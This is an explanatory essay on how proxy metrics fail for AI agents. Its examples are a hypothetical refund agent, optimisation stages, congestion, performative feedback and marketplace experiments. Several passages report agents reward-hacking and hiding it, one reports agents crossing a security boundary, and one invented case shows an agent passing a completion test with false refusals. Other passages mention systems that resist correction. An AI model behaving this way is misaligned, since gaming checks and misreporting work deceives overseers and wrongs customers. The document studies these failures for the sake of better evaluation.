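The defence works fairly well for a single list of refunds. Neth proposes comparing the cost of measuring the goal with the value lost by using the proxy. If rereading a case costs £2 and a wrong decision costs £50, rereading all 400 costs £800, which is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than 16 wrong decisions. If the metric misses only ten, relying on it is cheaper. But the manager can't know whether it misses ten or 100 without rereading some of the cases, and the number missed may change each time someone revises the agent to score better.

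### Evidence from current agents

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a score to do well on it without achieving what it was meant to measure. Neth cites Chen et al. (2025) as evidence that language models do this in coding and problem solving, and that they obscure it. In some runs of the *ScopeBench* security tasks, the agent crossed the boundary to get the code. A scorer that checked only whether the agent submitted the code would have counted those runs as successes.

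Optimisation can also exploit a benchmark without the agent intending it. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compared three automated methods for improving an agent built on GPT-5.5. Each method revised its own copy of the agent using a set of hard command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. The researchers then added new tasks and tested each agent on the combined set before and after a second round of optimisation. They ran every task twice.

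| Agent | Original tasks, after round one | Combined tasks, before round two | Combined tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions. Its first round raised the score on the original tasks by 8.3 points, but the revised agent did slightly worse than the unoptimised one on the combined set. The instructions had grown from 5 lines to 103 and were organised as lessons about particular tasks, with details that appeared to be copied from those tasks. After the second round they ran to 195 lines and the score was high again, but GEPA had now optimised the agent on the new tasks as well, so the score doesn't show that the agent had learned anything general.

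The copied details are better evidence of the problem than the fall in score. The percentages are consistent with GEPA's agent and the unoptimised one differing by one run out of 44 on the combined set. Meta Harness made only general changes to the software, yet its agent lost 9 points on tasks it had just been optimised on, so chance may have moved several of these scores. The winning method, RELAI-VCL, rejects any change that breaks something the agent could already do. It is a product of the researchers' own company, so an independent replication would be useful.

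A proxy can also become less informative at the level of whole models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmark results into an index of capability. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were close on the index, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). They also led on Epoch's own tasks, averaging 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

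A month later, the successors to those two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied on the index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. A company choosing between these two leading models by the index alone would have missed that gap. None of the six models in the November test met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

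The gap doesn't prove that anyone gamed the index. Hong and colleagues mention that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, but also that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. A model could therefore score well on the index without being trained for its benchmarks and still be weak at work that nobody can grade automatically. Epoch's tasks are also a small sample of one organisation's work, so a retailer would need to run its own comparison.

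### Raising the pressure in stages

For the refund agent, the manager can start that comparison with 400 past claims that reviewers have already decided. An automated tool writes new drafts of the agent's instructions, tries each draft on these claims and keeps the one that passes the completion test most often. The tool never sees the reviewers' decisions, which the manager holds back as a second measure. Trying more drafts puts more pressure on the completion test, so the manager increases the number in stages. The results, which are invented, look like this:

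| Drafts tried | Claims passing the completion test | Decisions matching the reviewers' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 86% |
| 4 | 92% | 89% |
| 16 | 95% | 90% |
| 64 | 98% | 84% |

The pass rate and agreement with the reviewers both improve up to 16 drafts, though agreement improves more slowly, as expected from regressional error. Between 16 and 64 drafts, the pass rate rises by 3 points while agreement falls by 6. With 400 claims, a fall that size is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The manager stops there and keeps the version from the 16-draft stage.

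To find out what went wrong, a reviewer reads the 20 cases that passed with the fewest tool calls and another 20 chosen at random. Eleven of the first 20 are refusals that cite the rule against refunding sale items, though the orders contained no sale items. The completion test accepted them because each had a policy rule and an order record attached. The random sample contains only one such refusal, which the manager might have dismissed as an ordinary mistake. High-scoring cases deserve extra attention because errors that greatly inflate a score are most likely to be found among them.

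The manager couldn't have calculated beforehand that trouble would begin between 16 and 64 drafts. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between the metric and the goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, because a system that passed the breaking point might resist correction. A retailer testing on old claims can safely pass that point and then return to an earlier version. Doing so is less useful on live claims, where the agent might pay or refuse hundreds of customers before anyone compares the two measures.

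The second measure, like a second model that checks the agent's work, helps only if it fails differently from the first. The Center for AI Safety uses a more independent check in its Remote Labor Index, where people compare an agent's work on freelance projects with work by a paid professional. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. Such comparisons take skilled people's time, so a manager would normally use them only on a sample.

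### Making a metric harder to exploit

Testing reveals a bad metric, but the manager can also design one that is harder to exploit in the first place. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, discusses several methods, mostly for organisations that measure people. Four of them would apply to the refund agent as follows:

| Method | Use in the refund case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Don't tell the agent which cases or features the reviewers will check | People work out the secret over time, and they may distrust a hidden standard |
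| Randomisation | Draw the weights on speed, accuracy and evidence by lot for each run | Random weights reflect the manager's priorities less well and can seem unfair |
| Diversification | Score bounced payments and repeat complaints as well as closed requests | Someone has to collect each new measure and consider how it could be exploited |
| Post hoc specification | Choose the measures after the run has finished | Feedback comes late, and whoever chooses can favour a result they already wanted |

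Some of these problems are smaller for software. An agent won't resign because its score seems unfair, though a clerk whose work the retailer compares with the agent's might object. Secrecy still becomes less effective over time. If the manager rejects every version that does badly on the hidden reviews, the remaining versions will gradually become fitted to those reviews, even though no agent saw them. Manheim recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it, as schools do with exam questions.

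Diversification addresses the problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem most directly. Manheim notes that a school metric with half its weight on reading and half on arithmetic gives no weight to science or art, and that even a rough measure of the neglected subjects can reduce the pressure to drop them. Extra measures don't help if the same trick defeats them all. For instance, adding exams doesn't stop students who cheat in exams. If the agent writes both the reason for a refusal and the summary that a second program scores, one false statement could pass both checks.

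To limit discretion in post hoc specification, Manheim suggests fixing a list of possible measures in advance and choosing only which to include, or how to weight them, after the results are in. An uninvolved third party can make the choice. The retailer could publish six measures to its staff and have an auditor pick three after each run.

Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how someone could exploit a metric before it is used. The manager can do this easily by giving a copy of the agent some past claims and asking it to pass the completion test with as little work as possible. This might have exposed the sale-item trick before the tool tried any drafts. To prevent the trick, the checking program can confirm that the cited rule applies to the order, but a reviewer would still need to check rules that depend on judgement, such as whether damage looks accidental.

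Metrics can also decay as circumstances change, so Manheim advises setting a date for reviewing them and naming events that would trigger an earlier review. The manager writes:

The team should test every new version of the agent on past claims before it handles live ones. They should tune it only on the completion test and give it no access to the reviewers' decisions. After 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts, they should compare the agent's pass rate on that test with its rate of agreement with the reviewers. If agreement falls while the pass rate rises, they should stop and keep the previous version. At each stage, a reviewer should read the 20 cases that passed with the least work and 20 chosen at random. The team should replace the past claims every three months, or sooner if the refund policy changes.

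Both measures cover only the refund claims. A version of the agent could improve on both by sending more cases to the reviewers, while reports of suspected fraud waited longer each month.

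## Identifying second-order effects that the metric leaves out

The refund agent's metrics score each request separately and add up the results. Even if every score is right, the total can give a poor picture of the week, because the week's value to everyone it affects has two parts:

value of the week = sum of the values of the 400 decisions + combined effect on everyone else

The metric covers only the agent's first-order effects. Nobody can divide the second-order effects neatly among the requests, because they depend on how many cases arrive in the same place at the same time and on how people respond to the agent's general behaviour.

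*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda for studying AI with the methods of social science, observes that AI designers tend to pursue goals in one arena and ignore spillovers elsewhere. Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents. They found technical metrics, such as success rates and speed, in 83 per cent and measurement over time in only 5 per cent. These figures are rough, since the separate percentages they give for academic and industry papers are both above 83. Still, an evaluation that ends with the task will miss most of what people do in response.

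### Congestion

An agent can do its own work faster by using up capacity that other work needs. For example, the refund agent sends 90 doubtful requests to the reviewers on Tuesday. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reviewers can handle 30 cases a day and that 25 other cases, mostly fraud reports, arrive each day. If the reviewers take the refunds first, a fraud report that arrives on Tuesday morning waits three days.

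The delay also outlasts the refunds. The reviewers have spare capacity for only five cases a day, so they need 18 working days to catch up. In that time another 450 cases arrive and wait an average of 1.5 days longer than usual, which adds up to 675 days of waiting. In general, if *n* referrals arrive together, the reviewers can handle *c* cases a day and *a* other cases arrive each day, then

total extra waiting = a × n² / (2 × c × (c − a))

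The total waiting time added grows with the square of the number of referrals sent. A single referral adds about 0.08 days, so 90 referrals would add 7.5 days if each arrived after the reviewers had caught up with the last. Testing the agent one case at a time would therefore miss almost all of the delay. The total also depends heavily on spare capacity. If 29 other cases arrived each day instead of 25, the same 90 referrals would add 3,915 days.

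*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) provides figures from Freelancer.com, a crowded online market where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Language models made proposals much quicker to write, but the employer still had to choose among them.

| | Before ChatGPT's release | After ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
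| Chance that an application wins, relative to before | 1 | 0.45 |
| Chance that a job leads to a hire, relative to before | 1 | 0.97 |

Freelancers were sending more than twice as many applications per job, while hires fell slightly. A tool evaluated on the number of applications sent would have shown a large gain.

AI didn't necessarily cause all of this congestion. The number of freelancers per job rose by 76 per cent, while the number of applications per freelancer rose by only 23 per cent. Some of the additional freelancers may have come because AI made applications easier to write, but others may have come for unrelated reasons. The website's own writing tool produced 14 per cent of the later applications, and Galdin and Silbert couldn't observe the use of other tools.

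### Adaptation to a new tool

People also change their behaviour when a tool makes a task easier. Before language models, an employer could learn something about a freelancer from a proposal written for a particular job, because writing it took effort. Suppose a tailored proposal raises a freelancer's expected earnings by $5. If it takes a skilled programmer $3 worth of time and a less skilled one $8 worth, only the skilled programmer will write it. Economists call such a proposal a costly signal. Once a tool can write one for a few cents, both programmers will send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

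To test whether this had happened, Galdin and Silbert examined about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the freelancer understood the job's goal, and compared a small sample of its scores with human readers' scores. They estimated effort from the time between a freelancer's first click on a job and their application.

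Before ChatGPT's release, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Higher-scoring proposals tended to take more effort, and freelancers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job. After the release, employers were willing to pay much less for a high-scoring proposal. Among proposals written with the website's writing tool, higher-scoring ones tended to take less effort, and scores no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job.

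Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and removed the written signal. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Skilled freelancers were hired less often partly because they tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage once price mattered more.

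The 19 and 14 per cent figures estimate what would happen if the signal were lost completely and nothing else in the market changed. They don't measure the change in hiring after 2022. The observed loss of predictive value is stronger evidence for the mechanism, though other changes in the market could have contributed to that loss.

The refund agent could face the same problem if it gives more weight to detailed, consistent claims than to vague ones. At first, such claims may come mostly from customers with real complaints. Once customers have assistants that can write a detailed account of any breakage, detail will no longer help distinguish real complaints from false ones, even if the agent reads every claim correctly.

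### Adaptation to a limit

AI companies currently disagree about how developers would respond if a measure became a limit. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. Its logarithm, which researchers call pretraining loss, describes the model after its first stage of training and before reinforcement learning.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as a shared measure of progress. The paper proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not account for reinforcement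 learning, which now teaches models many of their most useful skills.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the index that Epoch AI publishes.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
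| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. That is a flaw in the metric even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the limit. The second-order effect is that the limit would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

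Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, analysed 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75), which suggests that a cap would roughly halve the pace of progress.

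All 19 models came from developers who faced no such cap. If a cap led them to move staff and computing power into reinforcement learning, capability at a fixed perplexity could rise faster than in these data, and the slowdown would be smaller. Ivanov acknowledges this uncertainty and also doubts whether the trend carries over to the leading companies' private models.

Developers could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could have infinite perplexity because it never produced the letter Z and still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. The limit would also let companies store up improvements in training methods and use them all at once if it ended.

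Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because they think a partial delay is worth having and that developers could amend the standard as problems appeared. According to Faisal, Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The disagreement is partly about degree, since Pachocki also proposed using other measurements. Nobody has tried such a limit yet, so the move towards reinforcement learning remains a plausible prediction.

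### Loss of variety

A tool can help every person who uses it and still make the group worse off by steering everyone to the same choice. For example, ten research teams working on one problem without the tool would try ten different methods, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of working. The tool directs all ten teams to a single method with a 60 per cent chance, which will work either for all of them or for none.

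Suppose ten teams work independently on a problem, and each has a 40 per cent chance of solving it. A new tool raises each team's chance to 60 per cent, but it also makes the teams all succeed or all fail together. The chance that at least one team solves the problem then falls from 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.6¹⁰) to 60 per cent. An evaluation that averaged the teams' results would still count the tool as an improvement.

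Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for a similar pattern in real research, using 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognise the use of AI methods from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers that used them, and human experts checked a sample of its decisions.

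Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner. Some of that advantage could come from the kind of scientist who adopts AI, but among scientists with similar early careers, those who used AI still published more and received more citations.

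To measure variety, Hao and colleagues used a second model to map each paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on related subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. They also found 22 per cent less follow-on engagement between scientists around AI papers.

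The most likely reason that scientists who use AI gather around the same well-documented problems is that AI methods work best where data are plentiful. A topic's funding and initial appeal had almost no relation to whether scientists adopted AI to study it.

Hao and colleagues describe the result as AI shrinking the range of topics that science covers, but the comparison shows only that AI papers cluster more than other papers do. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so science as a whole could have kept or even widened its range. The risk of science narrowing is greater if AI papers become the majority. Most of the data also predate large language models, and the results for the latest tools are preliminary.

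In the refund queue, the retailer could lose useful disagreement. When five clerks handled refunds, they sometimes read an unclear rule differently, and the manager learned from their arguments that the rule needed rewriting. One agent will probably read the rule the same way 400 times. Even if it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks, its mistakes will be alike, and no colleague will have decided a similar case differently.

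### Feedback

Some systems change the data later used to train or test them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The bank's records then appear to confirm its estimate.

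The retailer has a similar loop. The team replaces its collection of past claims every three months and tests new versions of the agent against the reviewers' decisions on those claims. If the reviewers saw the agent's recommendations before deciding, they may agree with the agent more often because its recommendations influenced them.

A numerical example, adapted from one by Perdomo and colleagues, shows where this can lead. Suppose the retailer trains a model to predict whether a reviewer will reject a claim. Without the model, reviewers reject 70 per cent of claims that lack a receipt and 30 per cent of those that have one. When they can see the prediction, they lean towards it. For claims without a receipt,

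rejection rate = 70 + 0.2 × (prediction − 50)

A model trained on the old decisions predicts a rejection rate of 70 per cent, but reviewers who see that prediction reject 74 per cent. The retailer retrains the model, which now predicts 74 per cent, and the rejection rate rises to 74.8. After another round of retraining, the rate reaches 74.96, and it settles at 75, where the prediction and the outcome match.

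A model at this point is performatively stable, meaning that it has the lowest possible error on the data that its own use produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce. Write D(θ) for the cases that result from using model θ. Then

- θ is stable if no other model has a lower average error on D(θ).
- θ is optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower average error on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ).

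Retraining finds a stable model because it treats the latest data as fixed. In the example, the stable and optimal models differ:

| Model | Predicted rejections | Actual rejections | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old decisions | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The predictions for claims with a receipt mirror these and have the same errors. The optimal model overstates the rejection rate by almost seven points. It still has the lowest error because it pushes reviewers further towards rejecting one kind of claim and accepting the other, which makes their decisions easier to predict.

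A low error therefore doesn't show that the model is helping. If the reviewers' unaided decisions were right, then of every 100 claims without a receipt, the stable model leads them to reject five extra valid claims, and the optimal model leads them to reject 6.7 extra. The stable model would still look perfectly accurate, because it predicts that reviewers will reject 75 per cent and they do.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex, and if outcomes don't react too sharply to changes in the model. In the example, each round of retraining closes four-fifths of the remaining gap. If reviewers shifted their decisions by more than a point for every one-point change in the prediction, each round would push those decisions further from where they began.

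The proof also gives conditions under which stable and optimal models are close, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal in general. These results are mostly mathematical, and the experiment in the 2020 paper combined real data with a simulated response to the model. The results show that the loop can mislead a careful team, but the retailer would have to check whether its own reviewers behave this way.

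### Harm to people outside the delegation

The manager authorized the refund agent, and the 400 customers asked for its decisions. But someone whose fraud report waits behind the refunds has never dealt with the agent, probably doesn't know it exists, and has no reason to mention refunds when complaining about the delay.

This makes the harm hard to attribute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) recommends keeping an auditable chain from the source data through each decision and action to its effect, with an entry for every handover between agents. Such a chain would link the agent's login directly to the merged account. It is harder to build for the fraud queue, because reviewers choose what to read first between the referral and the delay. The agent's log contains 90 correct referrals and the fraud system contains some late reports,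 but no entry connects them unless someone records why the reviewers changed the order of their work.

Even a complete record wouldn't settle how to divide the blame. Suppose three departments each run an agent that sends cases to the same reviewers, who can handle 30 a day. If each agent sends 12 a day, the total is 36 and a backlog builds up. Removing any one agent would cut the total to 24 and prevent the backlog. A common test of causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway, and by that test each agent caused the entire backlog.

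Suppose that each agent sends 20 cases. Removing any one agent leaves 40 cases, which is still too many, so by the same test none of the agents caused the backlog, although each made it longer. The test works well for one agent and one broken vase, but when several agents share the reviewers, it can attribute the full harm to every agent or to none. Someone has to choose a rule for dividing the harm among them, and that choice is partly a matter of policy.

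A harm can also go unnoticed when it is spread over many cases. The 675 days of waiting average an extra day and a half for each of the 450 cases, and few people will complain about that. A handful of those reports may concern a thief who is still using a customer's card, so the average understates the damage in the worst cases.

Other harms are visible only across organisations. If 1,000 retailers use the same agent and it wrongly refuses one claim a week at each, every manager sees an isolated mistake. Together that is 1,000 wrong refusals a week, but only the agent's supplier, or perhaps a card company that handles the disputes, has enough records to notice the pattern.

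A small trial can mislead by finding a benefit that disappears as more people adopt the tool. The first freelancers to use a writing tool could gain because employers still took a well-written proposal as a sign of effort. Once many freelancers used one, that advantage was gone, and employers also stopped seeing effort in the proposals that freelancers had written themselves.

### Listing the effects for the refund queue

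The manager can't trace every consequence of 400 decisions, and trying to would be another endless task. The manager can start with the list of actions the agent may take: record a decision, pay a customer, refer a case and send an email. For each action, the manager names the people and systems it directly affects and asks who might respond, what they share with others, what they learn from the agent's work and what could build up if the agent ran every month.

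The reviewers and the fraud team should help with the list, because they know about pressures that don't appear in the refund records. To keep it short, the manager includes an effect only if someone can explain how it would reach a person and name a record in which it would appear. The manager then chooses one observable sign for each effect:

| Question | Possible effect | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
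| Who responds? | Customers discover that claims over £200 get a second look, and split large claims into smaller ones | Claims for £180 to £200, compared with claims for £200 to £220 |
| What do they share? | Refund referrals use up the reviewers' time, and fraud reports wait | The time within which nine in ten fraud reports get a first look |
| What do they learn? | Reviewers drift towards the agent's recommendations, and the team then tests new versions on their decisions | The difference in refusal rates between cases reviewed with the recommendation visible and similar cases with it hidden |
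| What builds up? | The agent misreads one rule in the same way every month | Card disputes that customers win after a refusal, counted separately for each policy rule |

To measure the third sign, the retailer has to make a small change to the work by hiding the recommendation from reviewers in some randomly chosen cases. The other three come from records the retailer already keeps. For fraud reports, the manager doesn't use the average wait, because it could look normal while a few urgent reports sat unread. Disputes take weeks to arrive, so the manager can't use the fourth sign to assess this month's run until the next one is under way.

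All four are guardrail metrics, which means the manager watches them for harm and doesn't ask anyone to maximise them. The agent can't access the records behind them and gets no credit for improving them. If it earned credit for a short fraud queue, it could stop referring doubtful refunds and decide them itself.

The three signs that come from existing records also need a baseline, so the manager collects those figures for the eight weeks before the agent started. The comparison of refusal rates doesn't need earlier figures, because the cases reviewed with the recommendation hidden serve as its baseline. In this invented case, nine in ten fraud reports normally get a first look within one working day. In the week of the refund run, it took four working days to reach the same share. One of the reviewers was also on leave that week, so the manager can't tell from this figure alone how much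 of the delay came from the agent's referrals.

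## Measuring effects that spread beyond the cases treated

During the refund run, fraud reports waited longer than usual, but one reviewer was also on leave. A randomised comparison, which companies often call an A/B test, can separate causes like these. An experimenter assigns each customer by chance to a treated group, which gets the change, or a control group, which doesn't, and then calculates

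estimated effect = average outcome in the treated group − average outcome in the control group

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the change. A reviewer's leave would delay both groups equally, so the delay would cancel out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's.

The method also assumes that one customer's outcome doesn't depend on which group other customers are in. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference between units, which here are customers.

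To decide whether to use the agent for everyone, the manager needs the total effect:

total effect = average outcome if everyone is treated − average outcome if nobody is treated

Nobody can observe both what happens when every customer is treated and what happens when none are. A trial that treats half the customers estimates the difference correctly if there is no interference, meaning that treating one customer doesn't affect the others. Each group then behaves as it would if every customer were in it. Interference changes how both groups behave, so the estimate can be wrong.

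### A trial that overstates the gain

Suppose the retailer is considering using the agent for all its refund requests, including those that aren't overdue. In this invented example, customers currently wait 10 days for a refund. During a trial, the agent handles a random half of new requests and clerks handle the rest. The agent's customers wait 4 days and the clerks' customers wait 12, an apparent gain of 8 days. The retailer then gives every request to the agent, and customers wait 7 days, so the true gain is 3 days from the original 10.

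The agent does save each of its own customers 8 days. But it refers more cases to the reviewers than the clerks do, and the congestion delays everyone:

| Requests the agent handles | Delay from congestion | Wait with the agent | Wait with a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | – | 10 days |
| Half | 2 days | 4 days | 12 days |
| All | 5 days | 7 days | – |

The 2-day delay affects both groups in the trial, so subtracting one group's wait from the other's removes it, just as it would remove the effect of a reviewer's leave. A larger trial would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. One clue to the delay is that cutting 8 days from the starting wait of 10 would leave customers waiting 2 days, but the agent's customers waited 4.

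The trial can't measure the delay to fraud reports. One team reads all of them, so there is a single average wait and nothing to compare it with.

### Randomising clusters

If interference happens mainly within identifiable groups, experimenters can give every case in a group the same treatment. A treated group then resembles a small version of the fully treated system.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, tested for this bias in an Airbnb experiment that charged a higher platform fee on some listings. Guests who turned away from a treated listing could book an untreated one nearby, which would make the fee look more damaging than it was.

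To measure this bias, Holtz and colleagues ran a meta-experiment, which compares ways of running a trial. They grouped 2.6 million listings into clusters based on which listings guests viewed in the same search. They assigned the fee listing by listing in a random quarter of the clusters, and to whole clusters in the rest. The estimated loss was 0.345 bookings per listing in the listing-level trial and 0.277 in the cluster-level trial. The difference, 0.068, is 19.76 per cent of the listing-level estimate, give or take 9.06 percentage points.

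That estimate of the bias is a minimum, because guests also compare listings in different clusters. The existence of the bias is more certain than its size. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the research, estimated it at 32.60 per cent. The paper also described a meta-experiment on price suggestions, which was too small to detect anything but extremely severe bias.

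Randomizing by cluster makes the estimate less precise, because listings in the same cluster no longer provide independent evidence. The cluster-level trial on Airbnb had three times as many listings as the listing-level one but almost the same standard error.

Finding good clusters is also hard. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, describe the problem at LinkedIn, where an experiment might change what viewers see and measure how the writers of posts respond. An older method assigned each viewer to the group containing the writers they interacted with most, but about 30 per cent of writers' interactions were with viewers in the opposite group. Discarding every writer who had more than 20 per cent of their interactions with the opposite group removed about 85 per cent of writers, yet lowered the overall share only from 30.03 to 28.73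 per cent.

Su and Yan instead removed the worst writers a few at a time and reassigned their viewers to the remaining writers, which brought the share below 10 per cent. Grouping writers with many viewers in common cut the spillover by about another 56 per cent.

These percentages measure contact between the groups, not bias. As a simple illustration, suppose a writer's response is proportional to the share of their interactions that are with treated viewers. If a share *s* crosses between the groups, then

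measured effect = (1 − 2s) × total effect

With 30 per cent crossing, the trial would measure only 40 per cent of the total effect, and with 10 per cent crossing it would measure 80 per cent. Interference here causes an underestimate of the effect, whereas competition for reviewers caused an overestimate of the gain. Su and Yan also derive a correction for the remaining spillover, but it depends on assumptions about how effects spread through the network.

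A retailer with 12 regional offices, each with its own reviewers, could give the agent to six of the offices, then measure both the delay to fraud reports and the wait for refunds. But with only 12 offices to compare, one office's bad month could hide a 3-day gain.

### Switching the whole system on and off

A retailer with one team of reviewers has no clusters to randomize, but it can use the agent for everyone in some randomly chosen periods and for nobody in others. In this switchback design, treated and untreated customers don't compete at the same time. The retailer can also compare the fraud queue's wait in periods with and without the agent.

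The main difficulty is carryover, when one period affects the next. In the earlier congestion example, the reviewers needed 18 working days to recover from 90 referrals. If the manager switched the agent on and off weekly, the backlog it caused would still delay fraud reports in the weeks when it was off. Comparing the on and off weeks would therefore understate the harm.

The manager could use six-week periods and discard the first four weeks of each. Ten periods would take 60 weeks and yield 20 weeks of usable data. The Christmas rush and staff changes over that time would add variation. Switchbacks work better when a system recovers quickly. Holtz and colleagues consider them a poor fit for Airbnb, where guests often return over days or weeks before they book.

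### Splitting both sides of a market

Two-sided randomisation randomly assigns both customers and sellers to treatment or control, and applies the change only when a treated customer meets a treated seller. If a marketplace tests a badge for good hosts, only treated guests see it, and only on treated listings. Control guests see no badges, so any difference between their bookings of treated and control listings is a sign of interference. For example, they might book fewer treated listings because treated guests had already taken them.

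*The Double Diagonal Estimator* (Chawla and Syrgkanis, 2026) compares ways of calculating the total effect from such a trial. The standard calculation compares bookings between treated guests and treated listings with all other bookings. In the paper's mathematical model of a market, this calculation overstates small effects, and the paper's new calculation understates them. The new calculation is less biased if booking elsewhere is at most twice as attractive as booking on the platform. A platform could report both results as a range, though a real market may not behave like the model.

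The design also requires that the platform can apply the change to a particular pair. The platform can show a badge to one guest and not another, but it can't give a host a pricing tool that works only for some guests. The refund agent pays many claims without a reviewer, so these claims have no pair to randomise.

### Splitting the scarce resource

When treated and untreated cases compete for the same money, the experimenter can split the budget between the two groups. Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, developed this method for LinkedIn's advertising market. In their example, an advertiser already spends its full budget of $100, so a better way of choosing which members see the advert can't increase the platform's revenue from that advertiser. But if a trial uses the better way for half the members, the advertiser might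 spend $70 on them and $30 on the rest, and the trial would show a gain.

The budget-split design works in three steps:

1. Divide the members into two groups at random.
2. Divide every advertiser's budget in proportion, so that each group has its own copy of every campaign.
3. Use the new version in one group and the old version in the other, and allow no spending to cross between them.

The advertiser in the example spends $50 in each group, and the trial correctly shows no gain in revenue.

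The published version of the research, *Trustworthy and Powerful Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2021), reports that bias from competition can reach 230 per cent of the treatment effect. This isn't directly comparable with Airbnb's 19.76 per cent, which is a share of the trial's estimate, not of the effect. Putting both on the same scales, and assuming that the bias exaggerates the effect, gives:

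| Trial | Bias as a share of the estimate | Bias as a share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refund example | 63% | 167% |
| Airbnb fees | At least 20% | At least 25% |
| Advertising, largest bias reported | 70% | 230% |

The 230 per cent figure is a maximum, so it can't be used as a standard correction for other trials.

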